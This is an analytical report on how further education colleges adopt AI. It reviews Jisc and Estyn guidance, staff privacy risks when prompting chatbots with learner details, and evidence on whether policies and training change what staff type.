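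The principals suggested the student interviews. A chatbot conducted all 136, adapting its questions to each answer. AI then combined summaries of the interviews into themes, which the researchers checked against a sample of the responses. Many students did not name their college, so the researchers know only that at least seven colleges took part.

Jennings and Brett distinguish "summative" from "generative" uses of AI. In summative use, a person asks for a ready-made answer, such as best practice for keeping adult learners on a course. In generative use, they describe their situation and argue with the reply. A manager might explain that the last bus leaves at eight, half the class works shifts and two tutors are about to retire. One tutor at a workshop explored building case studies for construction students around regional planning rules and local site conditions.

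Context plausibly leads to more usable answers, but the evidence is the researchers' own judgement of a few short workshops, and they did not test whether the ideas worked. A reply full of local detail may also seem more reliable than it is.

The same approach becomes a privacy risk when a tutor wants advice about one student. If she asks only how to help someone who keeps missing Monday classes, she will get a generic reply. The reply will probably be better if she adds that he is 19, has epilepsy, cares for his mother and works Sunday nights at the warehouse on the ring road, but several people at the college could then recognise him.

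The detail that he works on Sunday nights may account for most of the improvement. She could leave out the other details and add one only if the reply shows it is needed. A good general rule would be to describe the course and its constraints fully but say little about the learner. Some facts about the college also need care. For example, a list of planned redundancies is confidential even without names.

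### What Jisc and Estyn ask of colleges

Jisc has written several guides to help colleges adopt AI. One of them, *Leading AI in colleges*, is a framework for senior managers that covers skills and culture, technology, and governance. It recommends starting with a problem rather than a product, since AI will not be the right solution to every problem. It also advises colleges against writing their own AI software, because keeping it secure is "a challenge too far for colleges". However, five of the providers in Ofsted's study were developing their own chatbots for pupils.

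The framework also argues that most colleges don't need a separate AI policy, because their existing rules on data, assessment and IT cover the main points and because staff often can't tell whether a feature uses AI. This is good advice, since a tutor should be able to tell whether she may paste a medical note into a grammar checker without first working out whether it counts as AI.

Jisc's *Staff Guidance for FE* is a template that colleges can adapt. It tells staff never to enter personal or confidential information, or anybody's intellectual property, into websites outside the college's approved list. Staff may use such material only in tools the college provides, and within its policies. Anyone who uses an AI output is responsible for its accuracy.

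The sample prompts in the same guidance are less careful. In one, staff request a support plan for a learner with dyslexia, with a space for the tutor's notes. In another, they attach an attendance spreadsheet and request a list of at-risk learners "with reasons". Neither prompt includes a reminder to remove names or check which account is in use, and busy staff will probably copy the prompts without rereading the rules. The second prompt also encourages the AI to invent reasons, because a spreadsheet may show that a learner was absent without showing why. Jisc could improve this prompt by adding "use learner numbers, and do not guess at reasons".

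The guidance calls AI's efficiency "already proven in practice" and cites a pilot in which TeacherMatic, an AI tool for teachers, saved staff around three hours a week, about seven times the saving in the trial that Ofsted cites. The pilot and the trial may have measured different tasks, but Jisc also negotiates licences for AI tools and includes TeacherMatic in its recommended toolkit, so a college should measure the saving for itself.

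Jisc's *AI maturity toolkit for tertiary education* (2026) describes five stages, from trying to understand AI to being "optimised or transformed" by it. Jisc places most colleges and universities between the third stage, "operational", and the fourth, "embedded". An operational institution has agreed principles and a systematic training programme. Jisc's placement seems optimistic for further education, since few leaders in the Education and Training Foundation's survey thought their organisation was well prepared.

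The order of the stages is also questionable. Colleges review their monitoring procedures in the third stage, when AI already runs some live processes, but Jisc does not expect mature, continuous monitoring until the fourth. The college with the enquiry chatbot would need someone to read the chatbot's answers from the first day.

Estyn instead offers colleges 18 questions to discuss. They include whether staff and learners know why the college uses AI, whether unequal access further disadvantages poorer learners, and whether AI helps learners with additional needs without making them dependent on it. These are good questions for a meeting, but most begin with "How well", "How effectively" or "To what extent", so a management team could answer "fairly well" each time without changing anything.

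The table compares what the documents require.

| Document | Evidence | Person responsible | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jisc's staff guidance | Checks on each output, and records of how staff use data | Whoever uses the output | Not covered |
| Jisc's framework | Effects on workload, quality and learners' experience | A senior manager | Asks for monitoring but sets no stopping point |
| Jisc's maturity toolkit | Continuous monitoring by the fourth stage | Not specified | Not covered |
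| Estyn's questions | One question on how the college evaluates impact | Not specified | Not covered |

The last column is excusable because a national body cannot know how many errors a particular college should tolerate, but it could still ask each college to write down a limit. Estyn's questions would also be more demanding if they required countable answers. For example, "How well do staff understand their role in supporting data protection?" could become "In the last 20 prompts that volunteers shared, how many identified a learner?"

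### Do the rules change what staff type?

Training, policies and lists of approved tools protect learners only if they change what people enter into AI tools. No study seems to have measured whether they do in colleges, and the evidence from elsewhere is limited.

Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work, 25 of them in education or research. Respondents judged 11 true-or-false statements about how ChatGPT handles data and got 36% right on average. Guessing would have scored about 50%, but the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. Nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise their personal information.

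People whose employers had a policy on generative AI scored slightly higher but still averaged under 40%. Having a policy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores, and employers that write policies may also hire more careful people. The type of policy made little difference. People with a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, which may be good for their work but gives them more chances to disclose something.

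The survey answers date from around early 2024, when few workplaces had institutional accounts. They suggest that publishing a policy does not teach staff much about where their prompts go. A policy could still work without that knowledge if it contained one simple rule that staff followed, but the survey cannot show whether they did because it did not examine what anyone typed.

ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports on a larger survey, a 2025 poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, in which 58% of AI users had received no training on the technology's security or privacy risks. The survey does not settle this point either, because the two percentages, though alarming together, do not show that the untrained people were the ones who disclosed information.

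Training in colleges also tends to miss the people who need it most. Estyn found that it was usually optional in Wales, which left confidence uneven. Welsh learners used tools outside their colleges' preferred platforms, but lists of approved tools may still have had some effect, because learners might have used even more unapproved tools without them.

Reminding people about privacy as they type may work better than a course. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built an imitation of ChatGPT that checked each message for names, addresses, dates of birth and similar details. When it found any, it offered to remove them, replace them with false ones or make them vaguer. Ten American computing students tried it on tasks such as writing emails and summarising documents.

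Before the study, all ten students knew that they could leave sensitive information out, but only three mentioned masking individual details. At least a week afterwards, all ten mentioned it. The warnings taught them less about ChatGPT's settings. Two students had mentioned opting out of training beforehand, and only one did afterwards. The study was tiny, had no comparison group, and tested what students remembered rather than what they later typed. The checker would also have missed the nurse from Khartoum, who can be identified from her story.

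Warnings can also lose their effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that warns chatbot users about risks, cites earlier research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. The extension also sends the conversation to a second AI model for analysis, which may expose a learner's details to another company.

A college could test its training without reading anyone's real prompts. It could give 20 tutors an invented note about a learner, ask them to get advice from the approved tool, and count how many of the note's ten identifying details each tutor enters. If the average is six before training and still six a month later, the college should change the training.

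### When reflection becomes paperwork

A manager could reasonably object that this reflection will turn into form-filling. Estyn's 18 questions and the 16 in the checklists of Jisc's framework make 34, and a college could answer them all without looking at a single prompt. *Principles for the use of AI in FE colleges*, which Jisc wrote with the Association of Colleges, adds a statement of intent for colleges to adopt. Staff soon learn which answers get a tool approved. If approval is slow, some will skip the form and use a personal account, and the college will then know less about their use of AI than it did before.

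Jisc argues that governance "isn't bureaucracy" but the foundation for safe innovation. That depends on the college. A college can check this by looking at whether its process has led anyone to refuse, restrict or switch off a tool in the past year. If all 40 requests brought to an ethics meeting were approved, they may all have been excellent, but more likely nobody examined them closely.

Reflection doesn't require much writing either. The chatbot pre-mortem takes about an hour and fits on one page, and it changes what the college builds. The page is worth keeping in case the champion leaves and a successor needs to know why the chatbot doesn't answer questions about a person's own fees. A training provider with a dozen staff could manage with half a page, a name and a review date.
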